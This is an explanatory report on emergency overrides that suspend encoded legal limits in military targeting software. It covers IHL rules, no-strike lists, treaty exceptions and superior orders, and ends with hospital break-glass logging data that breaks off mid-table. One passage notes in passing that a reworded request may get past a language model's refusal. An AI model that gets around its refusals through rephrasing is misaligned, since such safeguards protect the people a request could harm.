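# Emergency overrides that suspend legal limits in military systems

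## What an encoded legal limit is and what it means to override it

An encoded limit is a legal or policy rule that programmers write into a military system so that the system blocks or flags actions that break it. An emergency override is a control that lets a commander carry out an action that such a limit would otherwise stop. The limit may protect hospitals, keep a weapon inside a given area, or cap the civilian deaths that planners may accept in a strike. Some limits come from international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, which restricts how armed forces fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. Others come from a force's own policy, above all its rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how troops may use force and are often stricter than the law.

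Software applies a rule as its programmers wrote it, using whatever data the system holds. If the data are out of date or the programmers left out an exception, the system can block a lawful attack, which is a false block. A correct block stops an unlawful attack, as the limit is meant to do. Overrides exist to lift false blocks, but the same control also lifts correct ones. The software cannot tell them apart, because if it could, it would not have produced the false block.

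### Three rules of IHL

Most encoded limits in targeting come from the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces all three to customary law and to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They also may not target fighters who have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to fight.

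Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Whether an attack meets this test depends on what one could expect beforehand, not on the harm that resulted. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive".

Attackers must take precautions before and during an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

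None of these rules requires anyone to attack, so a false block does not in itself break IHL, though soldiers may die as a result.

### How a rule becomes a setting

In a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), one author, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the choice about autonomous weapons is between a decision a human makes live and a decision process that humans defined earlier and encoded in software, rather than between human and machine decisions. An encoded legal limit is also a human decision made in advance. The lawyers and programmers who set it do so without knowing which building or street it will be applied to, or at what hour.

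The no-strike list is the best documented example. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015) set out how US forces should build one. Analysts gave each protected site a five-digit code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital, 43420 for a medical clinic or 77612 for a mosque. They determined its position, drew its outline and entered the record in the military's targeting database. A query for the protected codes produced a draft list, which the regional commander approved. Staff then had to check every target against the latest version before an attack. At that stage, the planning software holds only the site's code and its outline on a map, not the legal reasoning for protecting it.

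The list also mixes law with policy, since it could include sites that US forces spared to avoid damaging relations with partners or local people. The regional commanders had to keep a separate list of restricted targets, which were lawful military targets that forces could not attack by specified means, for political, intelligence or other reasons. A limit's policy margin is the part that is stricter than the law requires, and that a force may therefore lawfully relax.

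Permitted target classes instead specify what a system may attack. Bruun and colleagues describe autonomous weapons as using target profiles that programmers load in advance and that the weapon's sensors can recognise. A profile might cover a certain type of radar, and the weapon should then ignore everything else. Lawyers disagree on whether such a class is specific enough, since IHL prohibits attacks not directed at a "specific military objective".

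A geographic boundary is easier to encode because the software only has to compare two sets of coordinates, but the accuracy of the check depends on the accuracy of those coordinates. The Joint Chiefs warned that some imagery sources were too imprecise for automated damage-estimation tools.

To apply a ceiling on expected civilian deaths, a military must first estimate them. In the US method, analysts used population density tables to work out who was likely to be within range of the weapon's effects, then applied a casualty factor of 1.0 or 0.25, the fraction of those people likely to become casualties. If 40 people are in a neighbouring building and the factor is 0.25, the estimate for that building is 10. Analysts compared the total with a threshold called the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. A strike that exceeded it could still go ahead with approval from the Secretary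 of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement had delegated the decision. A former official described the same tiers in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, saying that the more civilians there were in the area, the higher the commander who had to approve.

The Pentagon removed the number from US doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, which quoted Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former human rights adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. She argued that without a cutoff or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

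A language model's refusal is a different sort of limit. Developers train models to decline certain requests, so a planner who asks one to draft a strike on a listed clinic may get a refusal instead of a plan. This limit lies in trained behaviour, not in a database field that someone can inspect or reset, and a reworded request may get a different result. Companies also set limits by contract. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports a legal battle between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the model Claude, after the company insisted on some limits on the use of its technology. That dispute is about terms of use and is not evidence that a model has refused a targeting task.

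Some legal rules can be encoded more fully than others. Experts convened by Bruun and colleagues in 2022 held that some rules require contextual judgements that no technical indicator can capture. Software can represent distinction fairly well as a list of places, provided the list is correct. It cannot represent proportionality, because a limit on deaths leaves out the military advantage they must be weighed against. Parts of the duty to take precautions can be encoded as checks on data. For example, the Joint Chiefs wanted the imagery behind a damage estimate to be no more than 90 days old, but let the joint force commander extend this to 180 days if intelligence showed no sign of change.

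Limits also differ in how strictly they are enforced. US planners could display the no-strike list as an overlay on their screens, which warns them but does not block any action. Designs such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" would instead withhold fire unless the attack met the encoded rules.

### A clinic with rockets on the roof

In a fictional case, troops come under rocket fire in a town. Their commander reports that the rockets are coming from the roof of a building and enters it as a target in the strike-planning system. The database lists the building under code 43420, a medical clinic, and the system blocks the attack. The commander may have the wrong building. The clinic may be full of patients, or it may have moved out a year ago.

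A clinic can lose its protection if fighters use it for attacks and other conditions are met, usually including a prior warning. Under the 2015 US instruction, only the regional commander or a designated representative could ordinarily change a site's status on the no-strike list, and the command had to record the time and the reason. Forces could skip that step when troops were taking fire from a listed site, or when intelligence confirmed its military use and the strike could not wait, unless the rules of engagement expressly withheld that authority.

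A program that only compares a target with the list has no such exception, so in the clinic case the block may come from an omission in the code rather than from the law. Programmers could add the exception as a condition ("troops are taking fire from this building"), but the system would usually have to rely on the commander to confirm that the condition is met, and entering that confirmation would have the same effect as an override.

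### What an override is not

Writers on autonomous weapons often use "override" for a human stepping in to stop a machine. Bruun and colleagues, for example, describe an operator who supervises a weapon and can override it. Aborting an attack in this way limits the use of force, and the law sometimes requires it. Overriding an encoded limit instead allows force that the system would otherwise block. A single control panel may hold both controls, but the reasons for making it quick and easy to abort an attack do not apply to releasing a blocked one.

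Correcting a wrong database entry also differs from an override. If the clinic has moved out, the remedy is to change the record, which removes the block for every user without suspending a rule. An override would allow the same strike but leave the faulty record in place for the next planner.

Wrong entries can also leave protected sites open to attack. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US records still classified the site as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that an analyst had remarked on changes there in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not linked to the targeting database. A no-strike check that relied on that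 database would not have stopped the attack.

A force can also change the rule itself. From late 2015 the Pentagon gave Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, the commander of the war against Islamic State, more authority to approve strikes that might kill civilians. Riskier missions had previously needed approval from a higher headquarters. Officials told Military Times that allowable casualties followed a sliding scale based on the target's value and location (*New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS*, 2016). Nobody had to override the old limit, because the new one would apply to all later strikes until someone changed it back.

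A waiver is a written decision by a named official that a rule or review will not apply to a given system or case. An official who grants one before a system reaches the troops has no target in view and usually has time to take advice, unlike the commander in the clinic case.

### One attack or a stretch of time

Overrides come in two forms. A single-action override releases one blocked action and leaves the limit in force for the next. The commander gets one strike on the building with the rockets, and a second request for the same address would be blocked again. A period suspension switches the limit off for a stretch of time and covers every action in its scope. The commander might switch off the medical codes for one district until dawn, and the system would then allow strikes on any clinic there, including clinics nobody had in mind when the suspension began.

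The pace of operations makes this difference large. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. At that rate, one decision to suspend a limit across a whole campaign for six hours would cover about 250 strikes. The same pace also makes a period suspension tempting, since a commander under heavy fire may not have time to justify each release.

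### AI in US targeting in 2026, and who decides

Much of the US targeting process now runs through the Maven Smart System, command software from Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) places Maven between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did in minutes much of the work of preparing target lists, which had taken staff hours in past conflicts. Lyngaas reports, citing several sources, that Claude has sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. By O'Connor's count, 13,000 targets had been struck within a month.

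Officially, humans decide whether to use lethal force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and the Pentagon places responsibility on the human operator and the chain of command. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". This policy establishes who is responsible for a strike, but not how long that person spends reviewing it or who helps them. At US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, cuts had reduced the team that works to prevent civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site.

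There appears to be no public record of a military building and fielding an override to suspend encoded IHL. The lack of a record is weak evidence that no such override exists, because armed forces keep most details of their targeting software secret.

The nearest known case comes from the same war. The Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts that some Iranian records were years old and needed fresh verification, but commanders disregarded them, according to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Antena 3's Romanian summary, *CNN*, adds that a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before it could join the target list. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, from Straight Arrow News, recounts that two of CNN's sources cited "expediency" as the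 motive and said the decision contributed directly to the Minab strike. These claims all rest on one CNN report with three unnamed sources, and the Pentagon has not published its findings.

If the report is right, this was close to an override, because the system raised a flag and an officer with the authority to dismiss it did so to save time. The alert concerned the age of the data, not a rule of IHL as such, though the duty to verify a target requires fresh data, among other things. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that would disqualify it. Some of those flags will be wrong too, so someone will need the authority to dismiss them.

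## Deciding which limits a commander may lawfully suspend

Whether a commander may lawfully suspend a limit depends on the rule behind it. Targeting software may apply the same block to a working clinic and to a warehouse that diplomats want spared, but a commander has far more freedom to lift the block on the warehouse. International humanitarian law has no general clause that lets a force set its rules aside in an emergency. A few rules carry their own exception, with conditions attached, and a force may relax any limit that it made stricter than the law.

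### Why an emergency does not suspend IHL

In the first article of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states undertake to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them "in all circumstances". According to the Lieber Institute's *Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions*, the phrase makes the duty independent of a state's reasons for fighting, so it binds a state defending itself as much as an aggressor. States must also take steps in peacetime to make their own forces more likely to comply. Programming legal limits into a targeting system is one such step. A state that also builds in a way to suspend those limits has to explain how doing so is consistent with its duty under the article.

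The phrase "in all circumstances" may add little by itself. Kalshoven, in *The Undertaking to Respect and Ensure Respect in All Circumstances*, asked whether it adds anything to the ordinary rule that states must keep their treaties. The Conventions' withdrawal clauses are better evidence that the drafters did not want states to escape their obligations in an emergency. A state may leave the Conventions, but if it gives notice while at war, it remains bound until peace has returned and the people the Conventions protect have gone home.

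The best-known ruling on necessity as an excuse is *In re List and Others (Hostages Trial)*, also cited as *United States v. List*, which the United States Military Tribunal at Nuremberg decided in 1948. Ten senior German officers stood trial over the occupation of Greece, Yugoslavia, Albania and Norway, where their troops had shot large numbers of civilians in reprisal for partisan attacks. The officers pleaded military necessity. The judges accepted that necessity allows a force to use whatever violence it takes to defeat the enemy, but only "subject to the laws of war". They thought the defendants had confused necessity with convenience and strategic interest. They held that Wilhelm List, the most senior defendant, had to follow the rules even if that meant losing a battle or the war. The tribunal convicted eight of the ten.

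Lothar Rendulic, another of the defendants, won on one charge with the same plea of necessity. In late 1944 he retreated from Finland into northern Norway with Soviet troops behind him, and his army destroyed the housing, ports, bridges and roads of the province of Finnmark. The Soviet pursuit turned out to be much weaker than he had feared. The 1907 Hague Regulations prohibit the destruction of enemy property except where the necessities of war urgently require it. The judges found that Rendulic had made an honest judgment based on what he knew at the time, and acquitted him on that part of the charge. The plea succeeded because the rule on property included an exception for necessity, but it did not help the officers who had civilians shot.

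The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that codifies international law, took the same approach in its articles on state responsibility. Article 25 lets a state plead necessity for breaking an obligation if the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and did not seriously impair an essential interest of other states or of the international community. A state cannot make this plea if the obligation itself excludes it. According to the commentary, some humanitarian conventions exclude the plea expressly, and others exclude it by implication because states wrote them for times of extreme danger.

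The commentary also explains that the drafters of IHL already accounted for military necessity when they wrote the rules. Proportionality is the clearest case, since the test weighs civilian harm against military advantage. A commander who applied that test and then also pleaded necessity would be counting the advantage twice. The ICRC's *Necessity (as a defence)* similarly explains that IHL is meant for emergencies, so it generally does not allow an emergency defence.

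Two of the Commission's other defences, distress and self-defence, have limits that matter for a commander under fire. Distress covers a person who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. It does not apply if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril, as an attack on a full clinic probably would. For self-defence, the commentary states that a country acting in lawful self-defence is still responsible for breaches of IHL.

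There is some disagreement about the starting point. *Defences to State Responsibility in International Humanitarian Law* (2022) treats all six of the Commission's general defences as at least potentially applicable to IHL, and sets only force majeure apart. Force majeure is an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance materially impossible, such as a storm that carries a weapon off course. An override is a deliberate act, so this defence could not cover it.

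### How human rights treaties handle emergencies

States know how to write a general emergency clause and have put one in the main human rights treaties. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) lets a state derogate from, or temporarily suspend, some of its obligations if it has officially proclaimed a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, must still keep its other international obligations, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. It must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends. It can never suspend certain protections, including the right to life and the prohibition of torture.

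Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) sets up a similar scheme for "war or other public emergency". It bars derogation from the right to life, except for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war. The lawfulness of an act of war depends on IHL, so a state cannot use this exception to avoid the rules on attacks.

Derogation is the closest thing in law to a period suspension, because it covers a whole class of acts for a stretch of time and requires notice when it begins and when it ends. However, only a government, not an officer in the field, can derogate, and it does so by public proclamation. IHL has nothing comparable for attacks. Article 5 of the Fourth Geneva Convention does deal with derogations, but it concerns the rights that individuals may claim when a state suspects them of spying, sabotage or other hostile activity.

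### Cultural property

The most detailed exceptions in IHL are in the rules protecting monuments, museums, archives and similar sites. The United Nations' *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* (1954), usually called the 1954 Hague Convention, covers cultural property in general and adds "special protection" for a small number of registered sites. The 1999 *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954*, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 2017, tightened the rules and added "enhanced protection" for listed heritage of the greatest importance for humanity. The conditions for attacking a site depend on which protection it has.

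| Rule | When a force may attack | Who decides | Warning | Written notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 Convention, Article 4: all cultural property | Military necessity "imperatively" requires a waiver | No rank given | None required | None required |
| 1954 Convention, Article 11: special protection | Exceptional cases of unavoidable military necessity, and only while the necessity lasts | Commander of a force the size of a division or larger | Reasonable notice to the other side, when circumstances permit | To the Commissioner-General for cultural property, with reasons, as soon as possible |
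| 1999 Protocol, Article 6: all cultural property | The site's function has made it a military objective and no feasible alternative offers a similar advantage, and only while both remain true | Commander of a force the size of a battalion or larger, or of a smaller one if circumstances leave no choice | Effective advance warning, when circumstances permit | None required |
| 1999 Protocol, Article 13: enhanced protection | The site's use has made it a military objective, and attack is the only feasible way to end that use | Highest operational level of command | Effective warning, then reasonable time to comply | None required |

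A division usually has 10,000 soldiers or more and a battalion several hundred, so for ordinary cultural property the 1999 Protocol leaves the decision with a fairly junior commander, who has to meet a stricter test. The 1954 Convention does not define "imperative" necessity, so an officer could interpret it broadly. Article 6 of the Protocol replaces it with two factual questions, whether the site is now a military objective and whether there is another way to gain a similar advantage. Software could display both questions, but a person would still have to answer them.

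Article 11 of the Convention also releases an attacker from its duty toward a specially protected site while the enemy violates that protection by using the site for military purposes. Whenever possible, the attacker must first ask the enemy to stop and allow a reasonable time for it to do so.

Under Article 13 of the Protocol, "immediate self-defence" can excuse an attacker only from obtaining the senior order, giving the warning and waiting for a response. The site must still be a military objective, attack must still be the only feasible way to end its military use, and the attacker must still choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise damage. An Article 6 waiver does not lift the ordinary precautions either, since Article 7 repeats the duties to verify the target and to refrain from attacks that would cause excessive damage.

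These rules do not bind every force equally. The United States has been a party to the 1954 Convention since 2009 but has not joined the 1999 Protocol. The basic duty extends beyond the states that joined the treaties. The ICRC found it in many military manuals, including those of states outside the Convention, and according to its study of customary law, attacks on major cultural property are lawful only in very exceptional cases.

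### Hospitals

Under Article 21 of the First Geneva Convention and Article 19 of the Fourth, a hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Treating wounded soldiers does not count, and neither does storing small arms that staff have taken from patients and not yet handed in. Even after a harmful act, protection ends only once the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit "in all appropriate cases", and the warning has gone unheeded.

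The Conventions do not specify the rank of the person who decides or require a written record. They require a time limit only in "appropriate" cases, which allows for situations where one would make no sense, such as when troops are already under fire from the building. The 2015 US instruction on no-strike lists similarly allowed forces under fire from a listed site to skip the usual step of changing the site's status.

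When a hospital loses its special protection, the patients and staff inside may still have theirs. The attacker must count them in the proportionality assessment and look for a way to stop the fire from the hospital while harming fewer of them.

### Food and water in a country under invasion

Article 54 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking, destroying or removing objects that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking-water installations, in order to deny them to the population. Paragraph 5 allows a state defending its national territory against invasion to derogate from this prohibition where imperative military necessity requires it, but only in the parts of that territory it still controls.

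This clause lets defenders use scorched-earth tactics. Neither an invader nor a retreating occupier can invoke it, so Rendulic could not have relied on it to destroy food or water supplies in Finnmark. Like the general waiver in Article 4 of the 1954 Hague Convention, it does not specify what rank a commander must hold to invoke it, and it requires no warning or notice. The main safeguard is presumably that a government using the clause would leave its own people hungry.

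A program could check part of this exception by using a map to determine whether the target lies inside the state's own borders and behind its own lines. The commander would still have to judge whether necessity is "imperative".

### Reprisals

In a belligerent reprisal, a state does something that would normally break IHL in order to make an enemy stop breaking it. Reprisals are the nearest thing in IHL to an authorised violation, and states have spent most of the past century restricting them.

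In 1948 the United States Military Tribunal at Nuremberg held that an occupier could shoot hostages as a last resort, subject to conditions that included a judicial finding that the grounds existed. A commander could skip the hearing only if he showed that the need for a reprisal was too urgent to wait for one. The judges suspected that wartime hearings might become "ritualistic and superficial", but thought them the best safeguard available. In 1949 the Fourth Geneva Convention banned both hostage-taking and reprisals against the people it protects.

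The 1954 Hague Convention bans reprisals against cultural property, and Additional Protocol I bans them against civilians, civilian objects and the natural environment, among others. The United Kingdom did not accept this in full. When it ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to take otherwise prohibited measures against an enemy that made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or protected objects. The conditions it set for itself are strict:

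- The sole purpose must be to make the enemy stop.
- The enemy must have disregarded a formal warning.
- The decision must come from the highest level of government.
- The measures may not be disproportionate to the enemy's violations, may not include anything that the Geneva Conventions prohibit, and must end when the violations end.
- The United Kingdom will notify the Protecting Powers, neutral states that look after each side's interests, of the warning and of any measures that follow.

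No field commander can lawfully order a reprisal against civilians, whatever the enemy has done. Even on the British view, the decision belongs to the government, so there is no reason for a targeting system to list "reprisal" among the grounds for overriding an encoded limit.

### Four classes of limit

With these rules in hand, a force can sort its encoded limits by what a commander may lawfully do about them.

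| Class | Examples | What the commander may do |
|---|---|---|
| Never suspendable | The bans on attacking civilians, on attacking fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and on causing excessive civilian harm | Nothing. An override here would release an unlawful attack |
| Suspendable only on the treaty's own terms | Protection of a hospital from which fighters are shooting, or of a museum that has become a military objective | Release an attack on that object once every condition is met, and only while the conditions last |
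| Policy margin | Restricted targets, sites listed for diplomatic reasons, a casualty cutoff lower than proportionality would require | Relax the limit, with the approval of whoever has authority over it |
| Error of the encoding | A clinic that has moved out, wrong coordinates, a legal exception that the programmers left out | Have the record or the code corrected |

In the second class, the commander suspends a limit in the software without suspending the law. For example, when fighters use a hospital as a firing position and ignore a warning, an attack on that position complies with the rule on hospitals. The software still blocks the attack unless programmers have encoded each condition of the exception.

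The US no-strike list mixes legal restrictions with policy ones, so neither the software nor the officer using it can identify which class a block belongs to unless someone adds a field for the legal basis of each entry. Legal staff could do most of this sorting before a war starts, when they have the time.

A single setting can also involve both policy and law. Suppose a force's cutoff is 10 expected civilian deaths, and the military advantage of a particular strike would justify no more than 20. Between 10 and 20, the commander is asking for a policy exception. Above 20, the strike is unlawful and no authority can approve it. The system does not contain this legal limit, which would be different for the next target. Forces have raised their cutoffs in wartime, so it matters where the legal limit lies.

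Correcting an erroneous entry may take hours when troops under fire may have only minutes. A commander could override the entry while staff correct it. The override would be lawful because the attack was lawful all along, but the commander would still have to do everything feasible to verify that the entry was wrong.

### Which class the clinic belongs to

The clinic with rockets on its roof can fall into any of three classes, depending on facts that the software does not have.

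If the commander has entered the wrong building as the target and the clinic is still operating normally, the block is correct and nobody may lift it. If the clinic moved out a year ago, its entry is wrong, and the building is open to attack on the same terms as any other building that fighters are using. If the clinic is still operating and fighters are firing from its roof, the treaty exception applies. The commander must warn them and give them time to stop, unless the fire is so immediate that a warning makes no sense. In either case, the commander must then weigh the harm to patients inside against the advantage of stopping the rockets.

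An override that was lawful can become unlawful within an hour. The 1999 Protocol's definition of a military objective, which matches the one in Additional Protocol I, depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time". Once the fighters have left, destroying the building may no longer bring any military advantage.

Suspending a limit for a set period is much harder to justify legally. A commander who switches off the medical codes for a whole district until dawn treats every clinic there as if it had lost its protection. No rule of IHL allows this, because a clinic loses protection only through its own misuse and after its own warning. A strike during the suspension would be lawful only if it would have been lawful without it.

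### Whether a blocked attack is an unlawful one

Some would object to calling a casualty ceiling a legal limit, because it limits only the expected civilian harm, while the proportionality test weighs that harm against the anticipated military advantage. *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* locates the test in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2) of Additional Protocol I.

Software with a ceiling of 10 expected civilian deaths would block a strike expected to kill 12 civilians even if it would destroy a missile battery about to fire on a city, though that strike might well be lawful. The software would allow a strike expected to kill eight civilians in order to hit one low-level courier, which might well be unlawful. On this view, a block does not establish that a strike is unlawful, and the override returns the decision to the commander, who already had the legal duty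 to make it.

The objection is right about casualty ceilings. In US practice, a strike above the old cutoff went to a higher authority for approval, which would make no sense if exceeding the cutoff were itself illegal. The ceilings therefore belong mainly in the policy margin, and a force may relax them without suspending IHL.

But the argument does not apply to the ban on attacking civilians, which involves no weighing against military advantage. There the uncertainty is about the facts, such as who is in the building. And a commander who releases a block on a proportionality ceiling must do the weighing that the program could not do. An officer who releases the strike because the software is "only policy", without weighing the 12 deaths against the expected military advantage, has not applied the legal test.

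The judgment in Rendulic's case suggests that a court reviewing such a decision might consider what the commander knew and whether they judged the situation honestly, rather than rely on how things turned out. The threshold for criminal liability is also higher than the threshold for breaching IHL. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that civilian harm will be "clearly excessive", so a released strike can breach IHL without anyone having committed a war crime.

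### What a superior's order excuses

In many forces, one person will decide to use the override and another will operate it. A captain may tell a sergeant at the console to release the strike, and both may be relying on an authorisation from higher up.

The judges in the Hostages case held that soldiers owe obedience only to lawful orders. An order to commit a crime may reduce the punishment, but it cannot justify the act. They made an allowance for a subordinate who did not know the order was illegal and could not reasonably have been expected to know. They also quoted a German court's 1921 judgment on the *Llandovery Castle*, a hospital ship that a German submarine sank before firing on the survivors' lifeboats. The German court held that the commander's order did not free his subordinates from guilt.

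Article 33 of the Rome Statute takes a similar approach. An order from a government or a superior does not relieve a person of responsibility unless three conditions are all met: the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available only for war crimes. The United States is not a party to the Statute, but its courts-martial similarly consider whether the accused knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

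An encoded limit could make this defence harder to use. A sergeant who fires on a set of coordinates may not know what is there, but one who releases the strike after reading on the screen that the building is a medical clinic has had notice. That notice is not conclusive, because the captain may say, truthfully or not, that fighters have taken over the building. If the system produces false blocks every day, the sergeant may also have learned to discount them.

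Permission in a military manual does not make an act lawful either. The defence in the Hostages case relied heavily on the jurist L. Oppenheim, who accepted superior orders as a defence and had written that view into the British military manual. The tribunal noted that the American rules of 1940 seemed to contain the same view, but held that army regulations are not a source of international law, though they may be evidence of state practice. By the same reasoning, a colonel who overrode the medical codes under a regulation allowing it would have followed procedure, but the regulation would not make the attack lawful.

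Senior commanders can also be responsible for what their subordinates do. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records the tribunal's ruling that generals in charge of occupied territory could not plead ignorance of reports sent to their own headquarters, and had to ask for more information when a report was plainly inadequate. Hermann Foertsch, a chief of staff without command authority, had known about unlawful killings, but the tribunal acquitted him because he had not ordered them, abetted them or taken a consenting part in them. If a force logged every override and sent the log to the responsible general, that general would find it hard to deny knowing about a pattern in it.

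Under Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A government that set narrow terms for the override would therefore still be responsible under international law if an officer ignored those terms and carried out an unlawful strike.

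## How hospitals grant emergency access and how often staff use it

Hospitals have let staff override the limits on access to patient records for at least twenty years, and some have allowed researchers to count how often it happens. The usual method is break-glass access, named after breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm. It immediately grants access that is normally forbidden and relies on logging and later review to deter misuse. A military override with logs and review would work the same way, so the hospital figures are useful evidence on whether those safeguards keep an override rare.

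Hospitals need emergency access because they cannot predict who will have to treat whom. In the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad argues that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that getting the information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

### From the denied request to the review

Suppose a doctor on night duty needs the record of an unconscious patient from another department. A typical break-glass procedure has eight steps:

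1. **Denied request.** The doctor tries to open the record, and the software finds that her role gives her no right to it.
2. **Warning.** A message tells her that she is not authorised and will have to answer for going further.
3. **Stated reason.** She picks a reason from a menu or types her own.
4. **Immediate access.** The record opens without anyone else's approval.
5. **Log entry.** The software stores her identity, the record, the time and the reason.
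6. **Alert.** A privacy officer or her superior receives a notice.
7. **Expiry.** Her access ends after a set time or when she logs out.
8. **Review.** Someone checks whether she needed the record, and the hospital can discipline her if she did not.

Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues reported in *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* (2010) that the log at the São João hospital in Porto, Portugal, also recorded people who read the warning and did not proceed. The hospital's software emailed a weekly summary to each user's superior.

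US rules issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require hospitals to establish procedures for obtaining necessary electronic health information during an emergency (45 CFR 164.312(a)(2)(ii)). Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses*, cite HIPAA as specifying a need for break-glass access, but the provision does not specify a method. A hospital could presumably comply by keeping an emergency password in a sealed envelope. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that HIPAA also requires logs of who opened a record, what they did and when.

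In some systems, patients can read the log themselves. *Access a patient record in an emergency (Break the glass access)* describes the procedure for clinicians who use Patients Know Best's shared health record. The clinician selects "I need emergency access for the patient's safety", reads a notice that the audit trail will record the event, and then has access until they log out. The organisation's privacy officer receives a report of every such access, registered patients get an email, and patients can look up who used emergency access to open their record. Helsenorge, Norway's public health portal, also shows patients which hospital employees have opened their records, according to its *Patient records* page.

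Patients may notice what a privacy officer would miss, for example that the nurse who opened their record is a neighbour or a former spouse.

### Norway: exceptions that became ordinary

In the best-known log study, from Norway, Røstad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital record system that made extensive use of access exceptions. They reported in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* that staff used these exceptions too often and too widely for them to be considered exceptional. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many entries contained only a preset or uninformative reason.

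*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) cites Norwegian figures on self-authorisation, another name for break-glass access. Staff had used it on about half of some 100,000 records, and about 45% of users had done so.

In 2014, Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, examined how four large hospital trusts controlled access to electronic patient records. Its report, *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, found that the preset reasons for opening a record did not suit the work staff did. The software also accepted any word or character as a reason, so a single full stop would have been enough. All four trusts had written procedures for routine log checks, but none systematically checked for snooping on its own initiative. The few checks they made were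 mostly at patients' request. The auditors concluded that whether a trust caught a snooper would be almost a matter of chance.

The health ministry held that wide access rights depend on good logging and effective checks, but staff at the four trusts had wide access without the checks.

At one of the trusts, the University Hospital of North Norway, one employee's self-authorised access opened the record to other staff for 24 hours, including people with no part in the patient's care. An override meant for a single action therefore worked almost like a suspension of access limits for a set period.

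### Porto: the same share of unauthorised readers

The Porto studies are more detailed because they cover the introduction of a new limit. A Portuguese law of January 2005 restricted genetic information to specialists in genetics. The hospital took four years and four months to implement the law in its software, and spent more than half of that time deciding what the regulation should require in practice. Its ethics commission authorised 11 doctors to read genetic reports directly, and everyone else had to use the break-the-glass override.

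In the first 15 weeks, from May to August 2009, doctors outside the authorised group tried to open genetic reports 385 times. They went ahead after the warning in 208 cases (54%) and turned back in 177. Farinha and colleagues considered this a success, partly because accesses had fallen from 21% of the stored reports in the same weeks of 2008 to 14%. But the hospital held three times as many reports by then, and the number of accesses had roughly doubled, from about 230 to 471. The 471 includes the attempts that doctors abandoned.

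Ferreira and colleagues followed the same system until the end of 2012.

| | Before break-glass (Nov 2007–Apr 2009) | After break-glass (May 2009–Dec 2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports available | 2,875 | 7,774 |
| Accesses by authorised staff | 159 | 567 |
| Completed accesses by other staff | 842 | 3,071 |
| Attempts abandoned after the warning | None (no warning) | 2,537 |
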